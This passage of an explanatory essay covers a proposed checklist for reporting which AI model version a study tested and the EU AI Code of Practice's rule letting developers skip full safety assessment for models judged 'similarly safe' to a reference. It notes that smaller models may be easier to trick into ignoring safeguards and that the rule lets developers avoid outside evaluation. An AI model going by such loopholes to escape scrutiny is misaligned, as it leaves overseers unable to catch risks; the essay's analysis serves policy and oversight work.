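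A paper could name its snapshot in the methods, pass the Core 3, and still claim in its abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. Gringras and Salahshoor want the two extra sentences in the methods section, although they themselves complain that doctors and officials often read no further than the abstract. Item 13 covers the match between evidence and conclusion, but a paper could fail it without being rejected. Journals could fix this weakness in the Core 3 by requiring the model's name and date in the abstract.

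### Whether qualified findings are useful to policy

Officials have to make rules for models that nobody has tested yet. If every study covers only one model snapshot in one month, they may reasonably feel that research can't help them. A long list of settings can also make an important finding hard to notice, and officials may ignore the list or the whole study.

The objection is right about long lists in abstracts, but it doesn't justify a broader claim than the evidence supports. A short claim is easy to use but can lead to bad decisions. A health ministry that believes "AI fails at diagnosis" might reject a current system that would help patients, and one that believes "AI diagnoses as well as doctors" might approve a cheap model that nobody has tested.

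Researchers can help by separating the result from their advice. The invented study could read: "In October 2024, a cheap chatbot misdiagnosed 60% of our cases. We didn't test stronger models. Hospitals should test the exact version they plan to use." An official can act on the last sentence without knowing what a snapshot is, and the advice will still be good when a new model comes out.

Authors can also say how far they expect a result to extend, as long as they present this as a judgement. "We expect stronger models to make fewer of these errors" is useful to a policymaker, and other researchers can check it later.

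### When one model's evaluation stands for another

A researcher who tests one model and writes about "AI" may unintentionally let that model stand for others. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, allows developers to do this deliberately under certain conditions. Signing the Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

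The chapter concerns what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". The experts who led the drafting expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs agrees to assess each model for large-scale risks before releasing it in the EU. The assessment always covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation.

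When developers choose which versions of a model to assess, the Code also generally requires them to consider the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could choose a small panel in the same way.

Developers can do less work for a "similarly safe or safer" model. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic releasing Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the most capable of the three, is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it has little more to do for Sonnet and Haiku.

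The developer must first have a safe reference model, such as Opus in this example. The developer must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have been through the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The new model must then meet three conditions, separately for each risk.

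| Condition for the new model | How it could still be more dangerous |
|---|---|
| The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm | It has an ability that the developer didn't think to look for |
| It scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk | The benchmarks are too short or too easy to show a difference |
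| The developer knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk | A difference exists but nobody has tested for it |

Inferring a weaker model's limits from a stronger model's is basically sound for capabilities. If the stronger model can't help someone build a weapon, a weaker one probably can't either. Many published studies instead draw conclusions about stronger models from a weak one.

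The reasoning is less reliable for behaviour. A smaller model may be easier to trick into ignoring its safeguards, even if it knows less. A cheaper one may suit a manipulation campaign better because it can send more messages for the same money. The Code tells developers to consider behaviour and scale, but they can consider only the differences they know about.

For example, a quick knowledge test would probably not have revealed the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o in the persuasion experiments.

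Short benchmarks can also miss a difference by chance. Suppose the reference model would get 80% of all possible questions right and the new model 85%. If each takes a 50-question test and their errors are independent, the new model has about a 30% chance of scoring no higher. The Code therefore tells developers to leave a wide safety margin. It doesn't give a number, so developers have to decide how wide to make it.

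The greatest concern is that the developer doesn't have to get an independent outside evaluation of the new model, give outside evaluators free access, or publish a summary of its model report. A developer that wrongly judges two models to be similar can therefore avoid the tests most likely to reveal the mistake. The EU's AI Office can ask for the developer's evaluation records only if it has a reason to look at them.

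Small increases in risk could add up if each new model served as the reference for the next. The Code appears to prevent this, because a model that skipped parts of the full assessment doesn't qualify as a reference. Models from before July 2025 are an exception, but this exception matters less each year. GPT-5 set the frontier at 150 ECI points in August 2025, so a new model no stronger than those older ones would now be at least 24 points behind the current frontier.

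If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the full assessment of the model that depended on it. That is a long time at the current pace of AI progress. A safer rule would require an outside evaluation within weeks whenever the original problem could plausibly affect the dependent model.

### Who could enforce disclosure

Journals have the most direct power over researchers. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest adding the Core 3 to submission forms and asking reviewers whether the reported settings support the conclusion. A required field for the identifier would be easy to check. But many AI papers appear first as preprints, and journalists may report on them before any journal receives them. Preprint sites could ask for the model and test date when authors upload a paper.

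Funders can pay for access to better models as well as demand better reporting. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that if grants don't cover expensive models, independent researchers will keep testing older ones, while well-funded laboratories with industry ties study frontier models. Running short written tests often costs little. A funder could set aside money for a final run on a current model just before publication.

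Companies that sell access to models could make disclosure almost effortless by giving researchers a downloadable record of each test, with the snapshot, date, reasoning effort and tools. They could also offer free access on condition that researchers publish the record. The companies shouldn't have the power to approve results, since they could then withdraw access from researchers who find problems.

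VERSIO-AI is still a proposal, and no journal or funder appears to require it. Gringras and Salahshoor opened v1.2 to public comment for 60 days and expect to revise Items 5 and 12. They list six papers as good examples and offer a free tool, FrontierLag, that estimates how far behind the frontier a paper's models were. The EU's safety chapter has more support. By August 2025, its signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Campos, while Meta had not signed.

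Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028. An improvement by then wouldn't show that the checklist caused it, because researchers might have started testing newer models anyway. A publisher with many journals could test the checklist's effect by introducing it at a randomly chosen half of them a year before the rest, then comparing abstracts from the two groups.
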